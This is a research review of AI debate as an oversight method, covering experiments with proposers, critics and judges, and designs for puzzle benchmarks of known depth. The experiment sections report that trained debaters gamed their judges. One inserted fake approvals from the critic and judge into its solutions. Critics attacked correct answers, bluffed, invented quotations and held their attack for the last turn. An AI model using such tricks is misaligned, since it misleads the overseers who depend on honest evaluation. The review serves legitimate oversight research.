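The researchers controlled each player's strength with best-of-*n*, in which a player draws *n* options at random from its pool and keeps the best. In a pool of *N* options, the chance of choosing the option ranked *r*, where 1 is the worst, is (*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ. With 50 options, a player picks the best one 2% of the time when *n* is 1, 18% when *n* is 10, and 33% when *n* is 20. The researchers could calculate all these cases from one tree and strengthen one player without changing the other.

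The tree is expensive because each turn multiplies its size. The critiques and rebuttals took 52,500 calls to the debating model per question and cost about $500. A fourth turn with 20 options would add a million calls, and a six-turn debate would need about 420 million, which would cost about $4 million per question at the same price per call. The method therefore cannot test debates as long as those in the theorems. The researchers considered a cheaper, partial search, but it would not let them adjust each player's strength afterwards.

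The researchers used 28 questions. Ten were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and the rest were grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and theorems to prove in Lean. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the main debater, with its reasoning turned off to save money, and Qwen3.6-35B was the main judge. The researchers picked questions that Sonnet usually got wrong but sometimes got right, so that choosing among its solutions could make a difference.

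Without a critic, a stronger proposer did about 20 points better on the grid puzzles. On code, its score from the judge rose while its accuracy fell, which is judge hacking. Adding a critic stopped this and raised accuracy. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on code and the grid puzzles, but lowered it on the Lean proofs.

Debate produced larger gains on code and grids than letting the proposer think for longer before answering, even when the thinking budget was as long as the longest debate. On the Lean proofs, longer thinking helped more than debate. The rebuttals may have done harm there because the judge could not check them. For example, the critic might say that a theorem cited in the proof does not exist in Lean's library, and the proposer was instructed to reply with the theorem's exact name. The judge had to answer in one word and had no access to the library, so it could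 only guess who was right.

### Why a stronger critic made no difference

Strengthening either the critic or the rebuttals had almost no effect on the proposer's accuracy. This is surprising if the benefit of debate comes from competition between the players.

For example, suppose the judge gives a wrong program a score of 0.8 and a right one 0.6. Three critiques of the wrong program lower its score to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, an average of 0.47. Three critiques of the right program leave it at 0.6, 0.55 and 0.5, an average of 0.55, so the right program wins. Choosing the harshest critique of each widens its lead, to 0.5 against 0.1, but does not change the winner.

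A follow-up analysis posted below the study separated the effect of averaging the score over many ordinary critiques from the effect of choosing the harshest one. Averaging helped a great deal, but choosing the harshest critique helped very little, except on code when the proposer could also reply.

This complicates the comparison between debates of different lengths. Without a critic, the judge read each solution once. With a critic, the judge's score was an average over 50 debates, and with rebuttals, over 1,000. Some of the gain from the extra turns may therefore have come from averaging out the judge's errors. On the programming problems, the researchers also let the judge reason and sampled its verdict eight times. This raised accuracy when there was no critic but otherwise changed little, and the debates still helped more.

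The combined results also hide differences between questions. On five of the ten programming problems, a stronger critic did help, because it was better at finding an input on which the program failed. In one of these five, the program had to calculate how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a tree. The proposer had guessed a formula that matched the one example it had checked. For a tree with a centre and two neighbours, the formula gives 6. A weak critic also calculated 6 and called the match accidental, which left the proposer with a score of 0.59. A strong critic calculated 4, which cut the score to zero.

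The correct answer is 5, because the first step reaches one neighbour and it takes four more steps, on average, to reach the other. The strong critique was right that the formula fails on this tree, but its number was wrong. The judge reached the right verdict without being able to check the calculation that persuaded it.

The 28 questions are too few to rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic. The proposer's accuracy also did not level off or fall once a critic was present, so the critic may have had little left to correct. The researchers found similar results on 30 questions picked more randomly, with a larger gain from rebuttals on the grid puzzles.

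### A critic with the last word

Another group trained its debaters by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earn high rewards. The questions came from the two hardest levels of a standard set of competition mathematics problems. Qwen3-30B played both debaters, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. A full run cost about $250, half of what the tree search cost for a single question, but it used a much cheaper model.

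The group compared four sources of reward. In the first, the judge read only the solution. In the second, the judge also read a critique. The third had four turns, adding a rebuttal and a final statement by the critic. The fourth used the true answers and served as an upper limit.

Proposer accuracy rose in every run. With Llama as the judge, the runs using the two debate formats did better than the run using the judge alone and worse than the run using the true answers. When Qwen judged its own debates, the four runs did not clearly differ. Qwen could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start of training, so an opponent had few judging mistakes to correct.

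Meanwhile, the critics learned to exploit the judge by forcefully calling every solution incomplete or inadequate, whether or not it was right. After the first 50 steps of the four-turn run, Llama's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more right answers. The same happened more slowly with Qwen as the judge.

In the four-turn format, the critic also learned to agree with the solution in its first statement and attack it in its last. The proposer's only reply came before the attack, so it had no criticism to answer. This effectively reduced the debate to two turns, so the format could not have shown the benefit that the theory predicts from extra turns.

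The answers kept improving because the training method compares eight attempts at the same problem and rewards those that beat the average. Suppose half the attempts are right, and the judge at first accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The average reward is then 0.65, and a right answer's expected reward is 0.25 higher. If the judge later accepts only 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, its accuracy falls from 75% to 57.5%. A right answer's expected reward is still 0.075 above the average, so training still pushes the proposer towards right answers, but more weakly.

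These results are preliminary. The plotted runs used a single random seed, and the group had worked more on its instructions for debate than on those for the judge-only baseline. Kenton and colleagues add that Qwen had nearly mastered the problems before training, and they think this is why the group limited the length of Qwen's reasoning. The group has suggested penalising critics for false attacks, or having both players write their last statements at the same time.

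### Training against a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both Alice and Bob. They did not train the judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. It judged each debate eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured Alice, she scored 0.75 and Bob scored 0.25.

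| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the answer alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the answer and a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critique therefore recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the judge alone and the true answers, or 45% of the gap. After the peak, accuracy fell when the judge read the answer alone and held steady when it also read a critique. This difference matters more, because on a task without known answers nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and stop there.

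Without a critic, Alice learned to include made-up remarks in her solutions in which Bob or the judge approved her work. About 90% of her solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss delivers nine letters in order during the day, putting each on top of a pile, and a secretary types them from the top. At lunch we know only that letter 8 has been typed. The task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. Alice answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of letters 1 to 7 are left, because she assumed that letter 9 would always be typed next. She added that Bob could find no flaws and that the judge would follow easily. The judge agreed with her. A critic could have refuted her in one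 sentence by pointing out that the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or that it may arrive later in the afternoon. Counting these cases gives 704.

The evidence for the higher peak is weaker than the evidence for judge hacking. The researchers pooled three runs without a critic and four with a critic, and had only one run with true answers. They report a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

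Debate also trained more slowly, which may explain some of the delay before hacking. The researchers cut its learning rate to a quarter and spent only half of each batch on Alice's solutions. Slower learning probably doesn't explain all of the delay, because Alice's solutions late in the debate runs did not show the same tricks.

The researchers matched each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent to check for the instability that Irving and colleagues feared. Both players improved at first and then levelled off, and showed no clear sign of cycling between strategies.

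### Keeping the critic under control

These results depended on limiting Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words. In earlier experiments without a limit, his critiques grew much longer, he won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is the default outcome of debate training unless something restrains the players. Bob also has the advantage of seeing Alice's solution before he chooses his attack, while she has to write a solution that will survive any attack.

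Even with the limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge rule against Alice. His instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but late in training he rarely did. The limit may also have left him too little room to explain a subtle mistake.

Bob could recognise mistakes better than he could convince the judge of them. When the researchers rewarded him for classifying solutions correctly, he learned fairly well, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. They suspect the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent for Bob to learn from or too hard to change. A better critic, or more turns for the same critic, may therefore achieve little unless the judge improves too.

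The study seems to contradict Arcadia Alignment on whether the critic needs to improve. In preliminary experiments, training Alice against a fixed critic worked no better than training her without one. In the tree search, an ordinary critic did as well as a stronger one. But the tree search only chose among solutions the model had already written, one question at a time, so unlike training, it could not find a trick that works on every question. Kenton and colleagues found that hacking appeared sooner when they used only a fifth of the training problems. They suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on many kinds of problems, whereas mathematical skills apply to fewer of them, so learning to fool the judge may generalise more easily.

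They also tried to make the judge's work easier without a critic. Asking Alice for short numbered steps gave lower accuracy and eventually worse hacking. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking. Numbered steps and a second solution apparently do not help much if nobody has a reason to point out the flaws.

### Did the task need another turn?

Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped their judge only after they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The judge then did best in the format with a rebuttal, second best with only a critique, and worst alone. The next table compares these results with those of Arcadia Alignment.

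| Task | Judge | Accuracy with a critique added | Accuracy with a rebuttal added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Answers in one word | Higher | Higher |
| Grid puzzles | Answers in one word | Higher | Higher |
| Lean proofs | Answers in one word | Higher | Lower |
| Competition mathematics | Reasons at length | Higher | No clear change |
| Competition mathematics | No reasoning, under 50 words | Higher | Higher |

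One explanation is that the weaker judges needed more alternations, as the theory predicts. A judge who can trace a program needs only a failing input, but one who cannot may need the proposer to write out the trace and then the critic to identify the wrong line. Kenton and colleagues kept the problems the same when they weakened their judge, but the weaker judge could settle less of each dispute alone.

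The other explanation is that the judge was easy to fool and the rebuttal partly corrected for that. Without a rebuttal, Bob easily swayed the weakened judge. He bluffed, invented quotations and claimed Alice had misread the question. A rebuttal lets Alice deny this, which would help even on a problem that an honest critic could settle in one turn.

The transcripts favour the second explanation. In one debate before the weakened judge, Alice solved a pair of equations correctly. Bob told the judge to look closely at a derivative in her solution but named no error. Alice replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge sided with her. Her reply only told the judge to ignore a bluff, whereas in the prime-counting game it would break a disputed claim into smaller ones. Kenton and colleagues found that her rebuttals also came to rely on capital letters and accusations against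 Bob. But the judge focused more on the mathematics when it had a rebuttal to read, which they take as tentative evidence in favour of extra turns.

The instructions to the critics support the same conclusion. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critic to concede, so the critic attacked every program, right or wrong. Elasky and colleagues let their critics agree, and these critics seldom attacked right answers. This difference may explain why rebuttals helped on code in one study and not in the other, although the tasks were similarly shallow.

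In the pixel game, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared once the judge had trained on the games, which suggests also testing debate with trained judges. None of the three studies trained its judge, so they cannot show how much of the benefit would remain with a judge who had learned to expect bluffs.

Extra turns don't necessarily protect a judge from its own weaknesses either. Voudouris's *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* argues that debaters can steer a debate towards the judge's systematic errors, and each new turn gives them another chance to do so. Voudouris proposes using juries, which help if the jurors make different mistakes but can do harm if they share a bias. Carro and colleagues tested groups of three to seven model judges and found that neither discussion nor voting significantly improved their accuracy. Weighted voting did help people, whose accuracy rose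 from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after.

The scoring rule may also have hidden a benefit of longer debates. Kenton and colleagues had the judge decide whether Alice's final answer was right, not whether her reasoning was sound. They point out that flawed reasoning can still lead to the right number, so when Bob finds a flaw, the judge may have to work out the answer independently. This is much harder than checking one disputed step, which is all the judge has to do in the theory.

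One of their transcripts shows the problem. Alice had to find the smallest value of an expression, and Bob pointed out that the expression could never reach the minimum she gave. The judge confirmed this, then spent several pages trying and failing to find the true minimum before ruling against Alice because of the flaw Bob had named.

If the judge had to grade the reasoning, as DeepSeek's verifier did in proof training, it could have stopped once it confirmed the flaw. Rebuttals would also have a clearer purpose. If Bob said that a step lacked a justification, Alice could supply one and Bob could dispute a single line of it, so each turn would leave the judge with less to check.

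## How to build a task that needs a known number of rounds

Most debate experiments started from an existing dataset, and researchers could only guess afterwards whether its questions were deep enough. Researchers can instead generate questions whose depth they set in advance.

### What the task must provide

| Property | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Known answers | Nobody can tell good verdicts from bad ones. |
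| Debaters who can solve the task | They miss winning replies, so extra rounds look useless. |
| A judge who cannot solve it but can settle the final sub-claims | An abler judge needs no debate, and a less able one gets the last claim wrong. |
| An adjustable number of alternations | A flat result may only mean that the task was shallow. |
| Decompositions of known stability | A missed flaw may reflect a weak debater or an argument that hides flaws well. |

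The number of alternations is the hardest to get right, because a problem with a long solution can still be shallow. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) labels each of 10,000 chess puzzles with the shallowest search depth at which the chess program Stockfish picks the right move. A search one move deep is enough for 7,748 of them, and only 462 need six moves or more. These depths apply to Stockfish, which judges positions far better than a novice does, so researchers would have to measure depth again for their own judge.

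A player can also reach the right answer by shallow reasoning. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) makes this objection to the games that researchers usually give language models, and proposes games in which each depth of reasoning leads to a different action. Another possible shortcut is a known theorem. *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) includes Chomp, a game about eating squares from a grid of chocolate. A judge who remembers that the first player can always win from the full grid can tell who wins without a debate.

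### A festival puzzle

Quantified formulas avoid these problems and can be put into ordinary language. Suppose a festival organiser and a sponsor take turns making yes-or-no decisions, and the finished plan must meet a list of conditions. Alice claims the organiser can meet the conditions whatever the sponsor does. In the debate, she makes the organiser's decisions and Bob makes the sponsor's.

In a tiny version, the organiser decides whether to book a hall, then the sponsor decides whether to bring a tent, then the organiser decides whether to hire a marquee. There are two conditions:

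1. The festival has the tent or the marquee, but not both.
2. It has the hall, the marquee or both.

Alice is right, because she can book the hall and then hire the marquee only if Bob brings no tent. Adding a third condition, that the festival cannot have both the hall and the marquee, makes her wrong. If she books the hall, Bob brings no tent, so she needs the marquee but can't have it. If she doesn't book the hall, Bob brings the tent, which rules out the marquee and leaves her with neither the hall nor the marquee.

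If the sponsor decides first, Alice is right again under all three conditions. She books the hall if Bob brings the tent, and hires the marquee if he doesn't. Her two decisions are now consecutive, so the puzzle has two blocks of decisions instead of three. A judge therefore cannot get the answer from the conditions alone.

A full-size puzzle might have 60 decisions, divided equally into *k* blocks, with *k* from 1 to 5. Keeping the total at 60 lets depth vary while length stays fixed. The organiser always decides first, and each turn of the debate fills in one block. The table shows how many ways of finishing the plan are left after each turn.

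| Blocks (*k*) | 0 turns | 1 turn | 2 turns | 3 turns | 4 turns | 5 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2⁶⁰ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2⁶⁰ | 2³⁰ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2⁶⁰ | 2⁴⁰ | 2²⁰ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2⁶⁰ | 2⁴⁵ | 2³⁰ | 2¹⁵ | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2⁶⁰ | 2⁴⁸ | 2³⁶ | 2²⁴ | 2¹² | 1 |

Suppose the judge can check 100 finished plans. The smallest number above 1 in the table is 2¹², or 4,096, so this judge can do little better than guess until the plan is complete. With ideal debaters, half the claims true and very few winning moves in the last block, accuracy should stay near 50% for debates shorter than *k* turns, then jump at *k* turns to the judge's accuracy at checking a finished plan. Further turns should not improve it. Each extra block should therefore delay the jump by one turn. If the judge could check 5,000 plans, the jump for five blocks should come at the fourth turn, and the jumps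 for other numbers of blocks should not move.

Researchers should score true and false claims separately, because debates that are too short may bias the judge toward accepting or rejecting claims. If Bob speaks last, the judge sees no reply from Alice and probably rejects her claim, whereas if Alice speaks last, the judge sees no objection and probably accepts it. Accuracy is about 50% in both cases, but the errors are mostly on true claims in the first case and on false claims in the second.

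The experiment could be small because the predicted jump in accuracy is so large. With 50 puzzles at each depth, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about seven points, and the jump should be nearly 50 points. If the judge gives a verdict after every turn, 250 six-turn debates would cover all five depths.

Stability is adjustable too. Suppose Alice's claim is false in a five-block puzzle, where Bob has two turns. If only one of his 4,096 options refutes her on each turn, a Bob who picks at random catches her about once in 17 million debates. If a quarter of his options refute her, he catches her once in 16. According to *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute, most practical computations will include at least one unstable step, so puzzles with one unstable turn among stable ones would be worth including. When Bob has the last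 turn, however, his winning options must stay rare, or the judge could find one by trying a few.

### Controls

Each debate should have the same total number of words, say 600, however many turns it has. Otherwise, debates with more turns may do better because they contain more text. Alice might also try to save a turn by writing out her answer to every move Bob could make, but in the five-block puzzle his first turn has 4,096 options, and at 12 words per answer, 600 words would cover only 50 of them.

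Shuffling turns between debates tests whether the replies matter. The judge reads Alice's decisions from one debate and Bob's from another about the same puzzle, in which Alice opened differently. Bob's decisions will then rarely refute Alice's. If accuracy stays high, the judge was getting the answer from something other than the replies.

Consultancy should do as well as debate on one-block puzzles, because the judge can check the consultant's plan. With two or more blocks, the consultant also makes the sponsor's decisions and can choose harmless ones. Debate's advantage should therefore first appear at two blocks. An advantage with one block would suggest that Bob was only making up for a careless judge.

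As in the re-run of the pixel game, researchers should also repeat the test with a judge trained on debates about separate puzzles. They must check that the trained judge still scores about 50% without a debate. If it does better, it has probably found a clue. In the tiny example, the false claim came with the longer list of conditions, so a judge could learn to reject long lists. Swapping one condition for another, instead of adding one, would remove that clue.

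The first debaters should be programs that play perfectly, as in the pixel game, to rule out weak play. Language models can then replace them one side at a time, with a solver checking each of the models' moves. Models may think several moves ahead without using what they find. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) examined the lines of play that language models considered in a two-player board game and found that the models did not act on their deeper search.

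### Placing the judge

Complexity theory gives a rough idea of what a language model can do as a judge. Nearly all such models are transformers, networks that process a text through a fixed number of layers. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey what these networks can compute:

| What the model writes before answering | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|
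| Nothing | At most those in TC⁰ |
| A number of words that grows with the logarithm of the input's length | At most those in TC⁰ |
| A number of words that grows as a fixed power of the input's length | Exactly those in P |
| As many words as it likes | Any that a computer can solve |

TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve if their gates can compute the majority of their inputs. The table assumes that the model's numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the input. The row for P also assumes a simplified form of attention, the mechanism that combines information from different words.

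The debate theorems assume a judge that can solve the problems in P, which corresponds to a model that reasons at moderate length. A judge that answers in one word, as in Arcadia Alignment's tree search, corresponds to the class TC⁰. It may be weaker than the theorems assume, though nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P.

Whether this matters depends on the final check. To check a festival plan, the judge can look at each condition separately and then see whether all of them hold. This takes only a few layers, so some transformer could do it in one pass. But a one-pass judge probably cannot follow a signal through a machine's wiring diagram for machines of every size, because each part may depend on the one before. A judge with no limit on its reasoning could solve the whole puzzle alone, so researchers have to set a limit.

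Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that connecting these results to the behaviour of trained models is still a central challenge. The judge's position therefore has to be measured. Before running any debates, researchers should give it three kinds of problem without help:

1. finished plans, where it should be nearly always right;
2. plans with only the last block missing, where it should be near 50%;
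3. whole puzzles, where it should also be near 50%.

A judge that fails the first test needs more room to reason or shorter lists of conditions. A judge that does well on the second can settle the puzzle one turn early. A judge can also look weaker than it is if its reasoning is cut off. An audit of Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) found that several versions of Claude often used up their reasoning allowance without submitting a move. Epoch now asks them for an immediate answer when that happens.

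Current models differ enough in planning ability for such a test. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, Cheng and Ling (2026) asked seven models to solve puzzles with up to 15 numbered tiles, without tools and in a single response. The table gives the percentage of plans that reached the goal.

| Model | Shortest solution 10–40 moves | Shortest solution 50–60 moves |
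|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0 | 10.0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 56.0 | 11.7 |

On the longer puzzles, Astra never failed and Luna nearly always did, so Astra could act as the debater and Luna as the judge. These boards also had more blocked squares, so length may not be the only reason Luna failed. But this task has no alternation, because Alice would list her moves and the judge would follow them to the end.

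Sliding-tile puzzles have a polynomial-time method for finding some solution. The box-pushing game Sokoban is harder. It is PSPACE-complete, so every problem in PSPACE can be translated into it in polynomial time. *SokoBench* (2026) recommends Sokoban as a test of planning because the game has no repeating pattern to exploit. The performance of the models it tested on simplified puzzles fell steadily once the solution needed more than 25 moves, though newer models have since appeared.

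Sokoban is also a one-player game. Its theoretical difficulty comes from puzzles whose shortest solutions are extremely long. When a solution is short enough to write down, a debater can present it as a certificate in one turn. A PSPACE-complete puzzle is therefore a good test of long debates only if it also has an opponent whose choices matter.

### Games and generators that already exist

Nobody appears to have published an AI debate about quantified formulas, or a benchmark that measures how well language models solve them. The closest match is *Solving QSAT problems with neural MCTS* (2021), in which neural networks play the two sides of a formula against each other. It has no judge, so it shows only that programs can learn the debaters' roles.

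Researchers could build on existing work, however. For one-block puzzles, *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (2025) already generates problems at ten levels of difficulty, with success rates from over 90% to under 10%, and requires a certificate with each answer. For puzzles with more blocks, *Reintroducing the Second Player in EPR* (Chew, Janota and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of logic problems that researchers can restrict to a chosen level of the polynomial hierarchy. It also identifies existing problems of this kind in TPTP, a standard library for testing theorem provers, and gives the level of each.

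The puzzles would then have to be put into words. *LogicSkills* (2026) generates logical formulas, translates them into both simple English and nonsense words, and uses a solver to label them. The nonsense version would be useful for debate because a judge cannot use background knowledge to guess the answer.

A word game could replace the formulas. In Geography, players take turns naming places, each beginning with the last letter of the previous one, and a player who cannot name a new place loses. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) notes that the general version, played on any map of allowed moves, is PSPACE-complete. With a fixed list of towns, the judge can check every move quickly, and researchers can limit the number of moves in a game. They would still have to confirm that a shorter search gives the wrong answer.

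### Why existing datasets run out

Elasky and colleagues tried many datasets before settling on five. They dropped BigCodeBench, APPS and OMNI-Math because too many of their labels were wrong. They dropped ZebraLogic, Knights and Knaves, HumanEval+ and the first ARC-AGI because their models already solved nearly every correctly labeled problem. The logic puzzles in ZebraLogic and Knights and Knaves were too easy even though a program can generate them, so a generator must also be able to produce harder puzzles as models improve.

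Wrong labels do more harm as models improve. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong, so that a right answer is marked wrong or the reverse. If the proposer is right 90% of the time, about 32% of the answers marked wrong are actually right. If it is right 98% of the time, about 72% are. A judge who correctly accepts these answers appears to be missing errors, so a better debate may lower the measured accuracy.

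Experts cannot always correct the labels. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, asked two clinicians to answer each of 319 medical questions that were difficult for GPT-4. The clinicians could search online and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. For 97 questions, neither chose the answer in the official key. The researchers could not tell whether the clinicians were wrong, the key was wrong, or British and American practice differed, so they marked these questions as unreliable.

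Saturation harms only some kinds of debate. If the proposer chooses its own answer and is always right, the judge has no errors to catch. But if researchers assign the sides, as in the festival puzzle, they need debaters who always know the answer and a judge who doesn't.

### Benchmarks built for oversight

*FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia and colleagues, has five datasets with expert notes on what is wrong in flawed solutions. They cover medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Researchers can use the notes to check whether a critic found the real error or rejected a bad answer for the wrong reason. In 2025, GPT-4o was about as good as other leading models at recognising that a science solution was flawed, but much worse at identifying the flaw.

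These notes don't give the depth of a dispute. Many of them point to the first wrong step, which a critic could name in a single turn. Most of the material was also too easy, even at the time. Lojban was the only part on which all the models tested fell well below human experts. On 18 of the 48 Lojban questions, a second expert objected that neither answer was grammatical, because Lojban speakers disagree about some of the rules.

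In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) propose a common way to compare oversight methods. They object that a judge who believes everything can score well on accuracy, even though the model would gain just as much by lying to that judge.

The agent score difference measures how much better a model does by arguing for the truth than for a wrong answer. Researchers run the method twice, once with the model defending the right answer and once with it defending the wrong one. In one version, the score is 2(*p* − *q*), where *p* is the probability that the judge gives the right answer in the first run and *q* is the probability that it gives the wrong answer in the second. A gullible judge that always accepts the model's answer has *p* = *q* = 1 and scores 0, while a perfect judge has *p* = 1 and *q* = 0 and scores 2.

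They tried it on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Some of the debaters had calculators, but the judge had none.

| Method | 2 turns | 4 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one speaker after the other | 1.387 | 1.366 |
| Debate, both at the same time | 1.383 | 1.423 |
| Consultancy, consultant speaks first | 0.348 | 0.327 |
| Judge alone | 1.235 | – |

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of turns. They suggest that the problems were too low in the polynomial hierarchy to show a benefit. The judge's score without help supports this explanation. It was 1.235, which means the judge already gave the right answer about 62 percentage points more probability than the wrong one.

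Their metric would suit the festival puzzle because it should stay near 0 until turn *k* and then rise to nearly 2, even if the judge tends to favour whoever spoke last. Their use of tools would also work here. If the debaters had a solver and the judge did not, the debaters could play perfectly while the judge stayed weak.

They suggested FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, as a harder test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model now scores 98% on FrontierMath's Tier 4. A weaker model could still judge debates about these problems, but a hard problem doesn't necessarily need many rounds. Some may depend on a single formula, and nobody has labelled the problems by the number of rounds they need.

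In *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, AISI notes that positive results beyond two turns have been hard to show, and asks for settings in which small models can stand in for large ones. The festival puzzle would fit, because researchers can shrink its blocks until a small model can debate it. AISI also asks for experiments on how small disturbances affect oversight. In the puzzle, researchers could reverse a known share of the judge's final checks and count how many verdicts change.

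AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* asks for questions on which a dishonest debater could win with an obfuscated argument. Researchers could reuse the false claim that a product of two large primes is prime, since only they would know the factors. AISI also wants problems that resemble future alignment research and on which larger models do no better than smaller ones. Puzzles about festivals and prime numbers do not meet that request.

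### Long proofs written by AI

Mathematics may offer more natural material. In October and November 2026, AI companies released long mathematical manuscripts written by their models, some with versions in Lean that a computer can check. The arguments are already nested, because each theorem depends on lemmas that depend on smaller lemmas. The Lean version shows which statements depend on which, and checking it gives a far more reliable label than a grader's opinion.

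To construct a false claim, researchers could alter one lemma several levels down, for example by removing a condition it needs, and rewrite the argument above it to match. Alice defends the altered proof. Bob challenges a lemma, Alice explains why it holds, and Bob challenges part of her explanation. They continue this way until they reach a statement that the judge can check. If each statement rests on ten others, there are 10,000 statements four levels down, but the debaters examine only one at each level.

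The depth would be less exact than in the festival puzzle. Two turns would be enough if Alice wrote out the whole proof, so researchers would have to start from a summary and limit the length of each explanation. Proofs are also unstable, and if Bob can't work out which lemma is false, he has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it.

When Lean rejects an altered proof, this shows only that the proof fails. The theorem may still be true, so if the debate is about the theorem itself, researchers need a counterexample or a proof that the altered statement is false before they label it false. They must also confirm that the manuscript and the Lean version state the same theorem. Once the manuscripts are public, later models may be trained on them, so a judge could recognise the original lemma and spot the change without a debate.

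### Why debate something a computer can check?

Problems that software can already settle are useful for testing debate. A solver can answer the festival puzzle, and Lean can check a formal proof. The experiment tests the debate itself, so the researchers need to know the answers and the judge must not. Engineers test a new scale with known weights for the same reason. The researchers can keep the solver to themselves or let the debaters use it, but the judge works without it.

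The objection is stronger when applied to what a success would mean. A festival plan either meets a condition or doesn't, but a person judging research advice may be unsure about even the smallest sub-claim. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that a method might do well only in areas where right answers are available, and Elasky and colleagues are unsure whether their results will carry over to less clear-cut tasks.

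A failure would also be hard to interpret, because language models might argue well about research in ordinary language and still play badly in a puzzle with 60 yes-or-no decisions. The perfect programs should therefore debate first. If they produce the jump at turn *k* and language models do not, the judge and the puzzle are sound, and the researchers can search the models' moves for the first one that turned a winning position into a losing one.
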